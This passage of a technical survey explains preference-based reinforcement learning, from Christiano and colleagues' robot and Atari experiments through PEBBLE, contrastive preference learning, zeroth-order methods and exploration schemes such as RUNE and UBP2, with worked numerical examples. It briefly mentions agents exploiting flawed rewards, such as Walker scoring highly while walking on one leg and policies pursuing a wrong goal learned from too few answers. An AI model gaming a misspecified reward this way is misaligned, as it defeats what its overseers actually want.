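The first experiments used eight simulated robot tasks. Five required a robot to travel, one required an arm to reach a dot, and two required balancing a pendulum. For each task, Christiano and colleagues trained an agent on 700 human answers and compared it with agents trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated answers, and with agents trained on the true reward. They removed the true reward's penalty for using a lot of force because a person can't see force in a video.

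With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it gives positive scores to behavior that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent gets credit sooner.

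A human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as a simulated one, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human answers did clearly better.

Each result from human feedback comes from a single run, while each result from simulated feedback averages five. When training is this unstable, a twofold difference on one task could easily be luck. Most of the answers came from contractors who didn't know the algorithm, but one of the authors gave the answers for the arm and for Cheetah, a two-legged runner, because time was short.

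The contractors were also told what to prefer. For Walker, another two-legged robot, they had to choose the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and use height to settle near-ties. For Ant, they had to put standing upright first and speed second. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply a stated rule to short clips well enough to train a robot, which is easier than conveying a wish that nobody has put into words. The instructions also explain the result for Ant, because they proved more useful than the bonus for standing upright in the true reward.

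### Seven Atari games and 5,500 answers

The games were harder. The agent saw only the screen, and Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score so that it couldn't read its reward there. Contractors played each game for five minutes before they compared clips, and they gave 5,500 answers per game. These results again come from a single run, while the simulated results average three runs.

With simulated answers, the agents fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning on several games:

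- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 answers were enough to match or come close to an agent trained on the real score.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, the agent eventually got near that level but took longer.
- On Space Invaders and Breakout, it never got there. It often cleared the first level of Space Invaders, and it scored about 20 at Breakout, or 50 with enough answers.
- On Enduro, a driving game, it learned poorly, but so did the agent with the real score. A player scores by overtaking, and random driving rarely overtakes anyone.

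On most games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human answers may have done worse because people make mistakes, contractors working on the same game may disagree, and contractors answered at uneven rates, so many answers could cover the same stage of the agent's progress. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

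In Enduro, by contrast, the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, even when the agent didn't pass one. The agent they trained beat the one trained on the real score with a similar algorithm, though a different algorithm, DQN, reached comparable results from the score alone. As with Ant, people helped most when they gave credit for something that the true reward reflected late or weakly.

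Five thousand answers took about five hours of work, which would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for one game cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that there was already little to gain from asking fewer questions. Their conclusion holds for a simple game with low-paid raters, but much less well when the rater has to be a surgeon or a pilot, whose time costs far more.

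### Why clips last a second or two

Clips of a second or two worked much better than single moments. When Christiano and colleagues cut the robot clips to one step, performance dropped so far that they would have needed many more comparisons to compensate.

Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips in that range, which were about 1.5 seconds long for the robots and 1.7 for the games. Their contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer.

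They also tested whether scores would work better than comparisons by training the reward model on the true reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, the model trained on comparisons still did much better. The size of the rewards varied a great deal, which makes scores hard for a network to fit, whereas a comparison depends only on which clip has the higher reward. On the Atari games, where the rewards were clipped to a narrow range, neither method did consistently better.

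### Behaviours without a true reward

The researchers taught Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using answers they gave themselves in less than an hour. With 800 answers, they taught Cheetah to run on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars, although changes in the background confused it.

OpenAI staff also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. Their formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the robot's height, the work its joints do and its backward speed. It produced a backflip, but they thought this flip much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons. The formula depends only on the current state and action, so rewards for single moments are enough to produce a backflip. The comparison of the two methods is anecdotal, because it covers one task and the researchers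 judged their own videos.

### Relabelling stored experience

On-policy learning is wasteful, since the agent throws away experience it could have learned from again. *Off-policy* algorithms keep each step in a *replay buffer*, as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and go back to the same records many times. One of them, soft actor-critic, trains a second network called a critic to estimate the return that will follow from each action. For every record it draws, it moves the critic's estimate towards

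reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

and then shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. (It also favours varied actions, which this formula leaves out.) Because the critic learns about actions one at a time, the records can come from old versions of the policy.

When the reward model changes, the rewards stored in the buffer become outdated. Suppose the first reward model gave Hopper 0.1 for being upside down in the air, because the expert had not yet seen a flip. After another round of answers, the model gives 0.9 for the same state. The buffer now holds thousands of records with 0.1 and a few with 0.9. The critic learns from a mix of the two, so the policy still partly follows the old reward, even though the expert's later answers contradict it.

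*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) fixed this by running the reward model over the entire replay buffer whenever the model changes and overwriting every stored reward. The rest of each record stays valid because an action's physical effect doesn't depend on its reward. Relabelling takes some computation but no new experience or answers.

PEBBLE otherwise resembles the 2017 method, with three reward networks and the same loss. The agent first spends 10,000 steps seeking unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show more than random twitching. It then alternates between practice and question sessions. With a budget of 1,400 questions on Walker, for example, it asked 140 every 20,000 steps.

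| Task | Who answered | Query budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Running or walking (Cheetah, Walker, Quadruped) | program | 400, 700 and 1,400 |
| Closing a drawer, opening a window or door, pressing a button | program | 2,500 to 10,000 |
| Opening a drawer, sweeping an object into a hole | program | 25,000 and 50,000 |
| Cart swinging a pole | authors | 50 |
| Hopper doing a backflip | authors | 50 |
| Quadruped waving a front leg | authors | 200 |
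| Walker using both legs | authors | 200 |

Averaged over ten runs, PEBBLE with 1,400 simulated answers matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in all three locomotion tasks. The 2017 method, rebuilt with a newer on-policy algorithm called PPO, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward even with up to 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in the six robot-arm tasks.

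This comparison changes several things at once, because PEBBLE had a different learning algorithm, a different way of choosing questions and the initial exploration. The rebuilt 2017 method improved on Walker and Quadruped when Lee and colleagues added the exploration to it. The later B-Pref tests were fairer because they gave both methods the exploration and the same rule for choosing questions. PEBBLE still did better on most tasks, especially with the robot arm. The direct evidence for relabelling comes from only one task, Quadruped with 1,400 answers, where relabelling improved performance considerably even without the exploration. This result fits the explanation of why old rewards do harm.

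The arm tasks needed far more answers than the walking ones, so "a few hundred answers" describes some of these tasks much better than others. The 2017 contractors took three to five seconds per answer. At that rate, 50,000 answers would take about 40 to 70 hours.

The results look far better with human trainers, who taught Hopper a backflip with 50 answers, where the 2017 team had used 900. They also used 200 answers to correct Walker, which had earned top scores from its hand-written reward while walking on one leg. But nobody compared the two backflip methods directly, and the trainers knew how the system worked.

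In the B-Pref tests, Lee and colleagues also plotted the learned reward against the true reward at each step while an agent swept an object into a hole and while Walker walked. The two curves rose and fell together reasonably well, on different scales. But the plots show only trajectories from policies that had finished training, so they don't show how accurate the learned reward was in states those policies had learned to avoid.

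### Recent changes to the design

Relabelling is also used with algorithms other than the one it was invented for. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model as the expert and DQN to learn the policy, and it rewrites every stored reward after each update of the reward model.

In a bigger change, comparisons now often supply only part of the reward. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) keeps PEBBLE's loop but starts from an existing rough reward and adds a correction learned from the answers. For a robot arm, the rough reward might increase as the hand gets closer to the object and the object gets closer to its goal. The paper also tests other starting rewards, including reward functions written by GPT-5, a language model, and rewards learned from demonstrations. It omits PEBBLE's initial exploration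 because the rough reward already draws the arm towards the object.

All three versions beat PEBBLE on eight simulated tasks with a program as the expert. On a button-pressing task, fine-tuning a reward learned from demonstrations stalled at a 20% success rate, while adding a learned correction to the same reward reached 100%. Policies trained in simulation also reached high success rates on a physical Franka Panda arm, after fewer training steps than the baseline's policies. Part of the gain comes from what the rough reward already contains, since PEBBLE had to learn the task from the answers alone.

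The correction is also limited to between −1 and 1 at each step, while the rough reward is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the rough reward gives +2 to a step that deserves −1, the correction can lower it only to +1. Cao and colleagues nonetheless report that the method coped even when they reversed the meaning of the rough rewards.

Some robotics researchers have stopped asking people questions during training. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) argues against the practice because users have to stay involved and the robot's early attempts may be unsafe for them or for the hardware. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits its reward model before training the policy, using comparisons in which people also give a reason for their choice, such as safety or smoothness. It then adds the learned reward to an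 ordinary task reward. The task reward may help to prevent failures like the endless Pong rallies, because it still guides the agent in situations the comparisons don't cover.

Other work changes how the model turns preferences into scores. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) encodes all the preferred trajectories together and rewards each step for its similarity to them, instead of fitting a Bradley–Terry model. One wrong answer then has less influence than it would if the model had to fit each comparison separately.

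Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, depart furthest from building a separate model for one task and one expert. They take a large network already trained on images and text and train it further on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. Given a video and a written instruction, the network estimates how much of the task is done at each frame, and that estimate serves as the reward.

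Robometer still learns from comparisons, but its training program makes them instead of people. The program ranks a success above a failure, a video that fits the instruction above one that doesn't, and a video played forwards above the same video with part of it reversed. A separate output of the network predicts these rankings, so they don't directly determine the sum of the rewards as they would in the Bradley–Terry model. Robot policies trained with Robometer's help succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best rival method in each kind of test. But its labels mostly record whether a robot did what the instruction asked and how far it got. A robot that slams a drawer may earn much the same reward as one that eases it shut, so learning which a person prefers would still require asking them.

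## Can comparisons train a policy without a reward model?

In PEBBLE and similar methods, mistakes in the reward model carry over to the policy. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, add that the reward model may rest on a wrong assumption about how people choose, and that it is hard to evaluate without a true reward. Several methods therefore train the policy directly on the expert's answers, though the number of answers they need varies widely.

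### Comparing what follows each action

*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011), the oldest of these methods, learns a ranking of the available actions in each state. It appeared in the same year as Akrour's first method.

The algorithm picks a state, takes action a, and follows its current policy to the end. It then returns to the same state and does the same with action b. Apart from chance, the two trajectories differ only because of their first action, so a preference between them is evidence about which action is better. After several repetitions, if a wins significantly more often than b, the algorithm records that a is better in that state. These records train one classifier for each pair of actions. In a new state, the classifiers vote, and the new policy takes the action with the most votes. The next round of trials uses this policy.

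This method handles credit assignment by brute force. In Hopper, it would mean stopping the robot in mid-air, applying one torque to the knee, resetting to the same state, and trying another. The method needs a simulator that can start from any state and a short list of actions, because even 17 actions require 136 pairwise classifiers.

The preference method can learn from a state without finding the best action there, because it uses every pair of actions in which one is clearly better. An older method used a state only when one action clearly beat all the others. In tests on mountain car and a pendulum-balancing task, clear winners became rarer as the number of actions rose from 3 to 17, and the older method succeeded less often, while the preference method's success rate held steady. A program derived the preferences in these tests from known returns.

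The group also tried a version of the cancer problem in which some treatments couldn't be compared. Survival always ranked above death. Between two survivors, one treatment ranked above the other only if neither toxicity nor tumour size was worse, so nobody had to decide how much toxicity to accept for a smaller tumour. The learned policy led to fewer simulated deaths than any of four fixed doses. But the algorithm compared ten pairs of trajectories for each of the six pairs of doses, or 60 pairs per state. Even with only one state per patient, the 1,000 training patients would require 60,000 comparisons in a round, far more than a doctor could answer.

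### The regret model of preference

A more recent method needs no rewinding, but it depends on a different account of how people choose. Most researchers who use the Bradley–Terry model assume that people compare summed rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how close each action came to the best one available.

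Let V\*(s) be the expected return from state s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The *regret* of the action is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which is zero for a best action and positive for any other. A segment's regret is the sum over its steps. (Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, regret usually means the return lost over the whole of learning.) The same logistic curve then applies:

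P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

Suppose a delivery van is five cells from its destination and each move has a reward of −1. In clip A the van drives two cells towards the destination, and in clip B it drives two cells away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that the expert is equally likely to choose either. Clip A has zero regret. Clip B leaves the van seven cells away after two moves, so the whole trip will take 9 moves instead of 5, which gives a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that the expert will choose A about 98% of the time.

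The two models also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins and brings a high reward, and the regret model predicts that people will judge the decision rather than the reward.

If people do answer this way, their answers are more informative. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers would identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, even if the expert never made a mistake and even if attempts could end early. Answers based on summed rewards don't guarantee this in either case.

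To test the model on people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards expressed as dollars. After removing those who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They measured the average penalty for each model's predictions on preferences it hadn't been fitted to. Giving each clip a 50% chance scores 0.69, while the summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. Among pairs with the same gap in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more.

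The regret model therefore predicted better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Knox and colleagues had helped the summed-reward model by collecting a second batch of pairs solely to improve it, because without them its learned policies did worse than acting at random. However, they tested the models on only one simple game, whose map made bad moves easy to spot. The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is less likely when a novice judges a difficult task.

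People can probably judge either way. Christiano's contractors were told to choose the Walker that had moved further to the right, so they were applying something close to a summed-reward rule. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and question design can push people towards one kind of judgement or the other.

### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use the regret model to turn comparisons into a loss for the policy itself. They start from an agent that, like soft actor-critic, maximises reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. For such an agent, a known result connects the best policy to regret:

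π\*(a|s) = exp(−regret(s, a)/α)

Here α sets the size of the bonus. Taking logarithms gives −regret(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s). With α = 1, an action that the best policy takes half the time has a regret of 0.69, and one that it takes a tenth of the time has a regret of 2.30. (The values behind this regret include the bonus, so it differs slightly from the version Knox and colleagues tested.)

The algorithm therefore doesn't have to estimate regret. It can put the log-probabilities of the policy it is training into the preference model, with later steps discounted:

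score(A) = α × (log π(a₀|s₀) + γ log π(a₁|s₁) + γ² log π(a₂|s₂) + …)

These scores take the place of summed rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the loss is the usual penalty for the expert's choice. Take two clips of two steps each, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9:

| Clip | Probability of first action | Probability of second action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.69 + 0.9 × (−0.92) = −1.52 |
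| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.51 + 0.9 × (−2.30) = −2.58 |

The scores differ by about 1.07, so the predicted probability that the expert chooses A is 0.74. The loss is 0.30 if she chooses A and 1.36 if she chooses B. If she chooses A, training makes the actions in A more probable and those in B less probable. Unlike a reward model, the policy can't add the same constant to every score, because its action probabilities in each state must sum to one.

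This is ordinary supervised learning on stored clips, with no critic and no trial and error. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores whole trajectories by their probability under the policy, which gives the same loss with γ = 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train language models, is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both segments start from the same state.

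Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained policies to a success rate of about 50%, recorded 2,500 attempts by each, and cut 64-step segments from the recordings. A program compared the segments by their estimated regret. The main baseline, P-IQL, fitted a reward model to the same comparisons and then learned a policy from the recorded data.

With 10,000 comparisons, the contrastive method did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policy received the robot's state as numbers. When the policy received images, the two methods were about equal on most tasks, but the contrastive method trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

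The contrastive method did better still when the program compared every possible pair among 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million comparisons. Even an efficient sorting procedure would need roughly 25,000 answers to rank them all. The labels also followed the regret model, which the contrastive method assumes. But Hejna and colleagues argue that such labels should have helped P-IQL too, because regret gives useful feedback at every step.

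The next experiment used answers from people, in a benchmark built on recordings of the simulated Walker and Hopper. A score of 100 roughly matches the performance of a fully trained agent. Preference Transformer is another method that fits a reward model.

| Recordings | Human answers | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, including expert runs | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
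| Walker, from an agent still learning | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, including expert runs | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, from an agent still learning | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The contrastive method clearly won on one set of recordings but did clearly worse on the Walker set. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker result may be evidence against the regret model in that case, because a single person answered the comparisons using a rule planned in advance. The result is weak evidence either way, since the Walker recordings also contained fewer good runs to learn from.

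### Asking about small changes to the policy

Zhang and Ying's method does not fit anything to the answers. It uses them to estimate whether a small change to the policy would raise the expected return. It is a *zeroth-order* method, meaning that it estimates a slope by comparing values at two nearby points instead of calculating a derivative. In outline, each update works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction v, with one number for each policy parameter, and create a second policy by moving the parameters a small distance μ along v.
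2. Run both policies and ask several people which trajectory is better.
3. Convert the share p who prefer the second policy's trajectory into a difference in return. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is ln(p/(1 − p)).
4. Average the differences over many pairs of trajectories, divide by μ, and move the parameters along v in proportion to the result. If the result is negative, move them the other way.

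If 600 out of 1,000 people prefer the second trajectory, the estimated difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With μ = 0.1, the estimated slope is 4.1, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameters by 0.41 times v.

Repeated answers are necessary because one answer gives only the direction of the difference. If 60% of people would prefer the second trajectory, estimating the difference from ten people's answers gives a typical error of about 0.65, which is larger than the difference itself. With 1,000 people, the error falls to about 0.06.

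The method works when outcomes are partly random and with preference curves other than Bradley–Terry. Zhang and Ying proved that it approaches a policy that no small change would improve, though a larger change might. In their bound, the error from having only M answers per pair scales roughly as d²/√M, where d is the number of policy parameters. Doubling d would therefore require about 16 times as many answers per pair to keep this part of the bound the same. They report that their algorithms outperformed DPO and PPO in simulated environments with random events.

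*Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to groups of agents. Each agent learns from comparisons between trajectories that show only itself and its neighbours. In one test, four agents, each with a 125-parameter policy, had to reach the same cell of a 5-by-5 grid, which they could do in four moves. For every update, each agent used 500 pairs of trajectories and 1,000 simulated answers per pair, or 500,000 answers. At three to five seconds per answer, the pace of Christiano's contractors, a person would need about 420 to 690 hours to provide the answers for one agent's update.

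A second test, with 20 predators chasing prey, used 200 answers on each of 100 pairs, or 20,000 answers per predator per update. In both tests the method beat DPO and an actor-critic algorithm that received the true reward. Dai and colleagues did not test it against a learned reward model, so their results don't show what benefit the extra answers gave. In theory, their method needs M times as many questions as one reward-model algorithm for the same number of updates and pairs. They accept this in exchange for a simpler procedure that needs fewer trajectories.

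In their results on the grid, adding more pairs improved performance more than adding more answers per pair. With 100,000 answers in total, collecting 200 on each of 500 pairs would therefore probably work better than collecting 1,000 on each of 100.

### Does removing the reward model remove its errors?

A reward model is useful when the query budget is small because it can score trajectories nobody has judged. The contrastive loss depends only on the clips the expert compared, so other recordings can help only if the policy first learns to imitate them. A zeroth-order method uses the expert's answers for one update and then discards them, because they concern a policy the agent no longer has. On the robot-arm tasks, the contrastive method used 10,000 comparisons, which is within the range PEBBLE used on similar tasks, and its policies learned from recordings of agents that already succeeded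 half the time.

Contrastive learning removes the stage in which an algorithm searches for behaviour that a faulty reward model overrates. But its loss can stay the same when the policy shifts towards behaviour the expert has never seen. Suppose we halve all four probabilities in the example above and give the remainder to actions that appear in neither clip. Both scores fall by the same amount, so the loss is still 0.30, even though the policy now often takes those actions.

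Hejna and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the rejected clip's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the original policy has a loss of 0.81 and the altered one a loss of 1.23, so training favours actions that appear in the recordings. This keeps the policy close to behaviour the expert has seen, but it also discourages good actions that nobody has recorded.

They also proved that the contrastive policy is always the best policy for *some* reward function. That function is the expert's if there are unlimited answers that follow the regret model, but with a hundred answers it may well be a different one. The policy can then pursue the wrong goal, just as it would with a faulty reward model.

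Methods that avoid a reward model can still depend on a learned judge. To work with only 100 or 500 human answers, Hejna and colleagues first trained a network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. The network doesn't score single steps, so it isn't a reward model, but its mistakes still affect the policy. Dai and colleagues similarly suggest that a pre-trained preference model could supply the answers their method needs. The agents would then learn from that model's judgements, including its errors.

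## How does the agent find trajectories worth comparing?

These methods, with or without a reward model, can only learn from behaviour the agent has produced. This is a serious limit at the start of training, when the policy chooses its actions more or less at random. Hopper, for example, twitches and falls over in much the same way in every clip.

### Why early comparisons teach so little

Suppose the summed rewards of two falls differ by 0.1. The Bradley–Terry model gives the better fall a 52.5% chance of being preferred, so the expert's answer is nearly random. We would need about 1,600 answers to distinguish 52.5% from 50% by the usual standard of two standard errors. If the sums differed by 2, we would need about seven.

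When an expert compares two trajectories in which the agent falls, even a correct answer leaves the reward model's scores for flips arbitrary. Lee and colleagues add that random behaviour is incoherent and probably hard for a person to judge, so the agent needs many questions before it makes any progress.

A perfect simulated expert hides part of this problem, because it ranks even near-identical falls correctly.

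The usual remedy is to give the agent an extra reward for trying something new, such as the bonus for unfamiliar clusters that Akrour and colleagues used in 2011. This uses environment steps to make each expert answer more useful. The methods differ mainly in how they define novelty.

### Exploring before the first question

During PEBBLE's 10,000 steps of initial exploration, the agent tries to maximise *state entropy*, −E[log p(s)], where p(s) is how often the agent visits state s. Entropy is highest when the agent visits all states equally often.

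Nobody can count visits to every state of a robot whose joint angles vary continuously, so Lee and colleagues estimate p(s) from distances. If few of the visited states are close to s, the agent rarely goes there. The exploration reward is

r(s) = log ‖s − sₖ‖

where sₖ is the k-th nearest state to s in the replay buffer. Suppose Hopper has lain on the floor thousands of times, so that the distance there is 0.01, but has reached the top of a high jump only a few times, so that the distance there is 1. The floor earns −4.6 and the jump earns 0. As Hopper repeats the jump, the distance shrinks and the reward falls, so the agent has to keep finding new states. (The algorithm also divides these rewards by their running standard deviation.)

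This early experience provides varied clips for the expert and, once PEBBLE has relabelled it, also helps to train the policy.

Lee and colleagues tested the exploration phase by training agents on the Quadruped task with and without it, using 1,400 simulated answers. Both versions relabelled old experience. The agent that explored first learned faster and finished with a higher return, even though its 10,000 exploration steps counted towards its training time. They tested this directly on only one task, but later methods have widely adopted the idea. For example, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) uses a state-entropy reward to guide the policy until the reward model is trained.

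The main weakness of state entropy is that it treats all differences between states alike. Quadruped's state contains 78 numbers, and an odd angle at one ankle may count as much as a new way of standing. The exploration also stops when the expert starts answering, so it can't help an agent that gets stuck later.

### Going where the reward models disagree

RUNE, which *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced, keeps exploring while the expert answers. It trains several reward networks from different random starting weights and gives the agent

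total reward = mean prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions

RUNE sends the agent to states where several models of the expert's preferences disagree, because the expert's answers about those states should be the most informative. Earlier exploration methods used disagreement between models of the environment's physics instead.

Suppose three networks all give 0.5 to an ordinary hop, but give 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 to leaning far backwards. The lean has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.24. With β = 1, its mean reward plus bonus is 0.64, which is higher than the hop's 0.5, so the agent tries it. With β = 0.05, the total is only 0.41, so the agent keeps hopping. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which compared its own method with RUNE, started RUNE's β at 0.05 and reduced it over time. With β that small, the bonus probably matters most when the networks rate two behaviours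 about equally.

The RUNE paper reports that the bonus reduced the number of answers and environment steps that methods such as PEBBLE needed. Later tests by other groups, also with simulated experts, were less favourable. On six robot-arm tasks, Ni and colleagues measured an average final success rate of 60% for RUNE and 53% for PEBBLE. *PB2* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) tested both methods on two navigation tasks with budgets of 4 to 20 answers, and RUNE scored below PEBBLE at six of the eight budgets. The results varied widely between runs, but a plausible reason for RUNE's lower scores is that, after only a handful of answers, the networks' predictions may differ mostly because the networks started from different random weights.

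### Planning in a learned model

A bonus for uncertain states works best once the agent has come across some of them. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, have the agent search for them in simulation first. Their agent learns three things, each with an ensemble of networks:

- a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action
- a reward model, which it fits to the expert's answers
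- a value model, which estimates the return that will follow after a plan ends

Before every action, the agent makes a plan:

1. It samples 512 sequences of actions, each 7 or 11 steps long depending on the task. Its learned policy supplies some candidates.
2. It runs each sequence through the dynamics model and scores the predicted trajectory.
3. It keeps the 64 best sequences and samples new ones around them, for six rounds in all.
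4. It carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again from the new state.

With 7-step plans, this takes about 21,500 simulated steps for every real one. The score of a plan with H steps is the expected value of

Σ γᵗ (r + λᵣuᵣ + λ_d u_d) + γᴴ (q + λ_q u_q)

where the sum runs over the steps of the plan. Here r is the predicted reward at each step and q is the estimated return after the last one. The terms uᵣ, u_d and u_q measure uncertainty about reward, dynamics and value, and the λs are their weights.

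Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer. A familiar reach for the handle has a predicted return of 5.0 and a total uncertainty of 0.4. A new pull has a predicted return of 4.5 and a total uncertainty of 1.4. If all the weights are 1, the plans score 5.4 and 5.9, so the arm tries the new pull. If a few attempts reduce its uncertainty to 0.3 without raising the predicted return, it scores 4.8 and the arm goes back to the familiar reach.

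As it learns, the algorithm raises the weights when the current policy's actions are less uncertain than those of a slowly changing average of recent policies, and lowers them when the actions are more uncertain.

When the query budget runs out, the agent stops planning and acts with a policy it has been training alongside the planner. This policy maximises estimated value plus a bonus for varied actions, with no reward for uncertainty. Unlike PEBBLE, UBP2 does not start with a separate exploration phase.

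### UBP2 on ten robot-arm tasks

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. A program compared 10-step segments by their true reward. The baselines were RUNE; Meta-Reward-Net, which also adjusts its reward model according to how well the resulting critic predicts the expert's answers; and a version of UBP2 that ignored uncertainty in both planning and choosing pairs.

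| Task | Answers | UBP2 | UBP2 ignoring uncertainty | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close door | 500 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 91.5 | 94.2 |
| Close window | 500 | 93.1 | 74.7 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Press handle | 1,000 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Press coffee button | 1,000 | 86.2 | 75.3 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
| Open tap | 2,000 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 83.1 | 80.1 |
| Open door | 2,000 | 70.7 | 61.5 | 41.7 | 48.2 |
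| Unlock door | 2,500 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Sweep object into hole | 5,000 | 36.4 | 1.1 | 35.5 | 28.3 |
| Open drawer | 5,000 | 77.7 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 38.1 |
| Hammer nail | 10,000 | 29.9 | 14.8 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Average | | 76.1 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 61.6 |

The numbers are success rates in per cent, averaged over runs and over a million steps of training. Faster learning therefore raises them, and they don't measure how good the final policies were.

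UBP2 scored highest on nine tasks, though only by a tiny margin on door unlocking and sweeping. Planning in a learned model doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because the version of UBP2 that ignored uncertainty averaged only about two points more than RUNE and almost never succeeded at sweeping.

Nabail and colleagues also switched off parts of the method separately. The average fell from 76.1 to 69.8 without uncertainty about the dynamics, to 74.3 without uncertainty about value, and to 75.5 without uncertainty about reward. (It fell to 69.3 when they removed the optimistic rule for choosing which recorded segments to compare.)

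Uncertainty about reward, the only kind RUNE uses, therefore made the least difference. Perhaps the three kinds overlap, since a plan that takes the arm somewhere new tends to raise all three. But these tests used five runs per task, with standard errors sometimes above 20 points, so a gap of 0.6 points could easily be chance.

Some of UBP2's advantage may also come from tuning. Nabail and colleagues chose the plan length separately for each task, and it had a large effect on sweeping, where 11-step plans cut the success rate from 36.4% to 15.0%. The method did less well with image inputs, beating the methods without a dynamics model on Walker but losing to one of them on Cheetah.

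Nabail and colleagues then tried reversing the sign of the uncertainty after training, so that the planner avoided uncertain trajectories. Success at opening the drawer fell from 77.7% to 30.8%. They suspect that the uncertainty estimates show where exploration is useful but don't reliably show where there is danger.

### What the regret bound assumes

Nabail and colleagues also prove a bound on UBP2's regret, here in its usual sense of the total return lost over N episodes compared with always following the best policy. With high probability, regret grows no faster than

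H³ √N (Γ_d^(3/2) + Γᵣ^(3/2)) + accumulated error in the value estimates

Γ_d and Γᵣ measure how much can be learned about the dynamics and the reward from roughly N log N noisy observations. For very smooth functions, they grow only as powers of log N. The bound on total loss then grows roughly as √N, so quadrupling the number of episodes roughly doubles it and halves the bound on average loss per episode. For rougher functions, the Γs can grow so fast that the bound on total loss exceeds N and is no longer useful.

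The proof needs several assumptions:

- The dynamics and the reward are continuous and fairly smooth, and the reward is bounded.
- Gaussian processes, a kind of statistical model that gives an error band with every prediction, represent both. Their suitably scaled bands contain the truth in every episode with high probability.
- Uncertainty about value is proportional to the accumulated uncertainty about dynamics and reward.
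- The planner always finds the best plan, although an appendix also treats imperfect planners.

Regret also grows more slowly than N only if the accumulated value errors do.

The experiments used ensembles of neural networks, which don't come with reliable error bands, as Nabail and colleagues acknowledge. A bigger limitation for our subject is that N counts episodes, not answers. The proof assumes that the comparisons have produced a well-calibrated reward model, without establishing how many comparisons that takes. (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove guarantees for learning from comparisons with randomised exploration, which is easier to compute than optimistic planning.)

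### When novelty has nothing to do with the task

An agent can keep finding new states that don't matter to the expert. If the task is to turn a lock, a robot arm could spend thousands of steps twisting into odd positions on the far side of the table. PEBBLE limits this waste by exploring for only 10,000 steps, and RUNE does so by shrinking its exploration bonus. UBP2 trades off uncertainty against predicted return, and stops seeking uncertainty when the budget runs out. But predicted return is unreliable early in training, so it may not steer the agent towards the lock.

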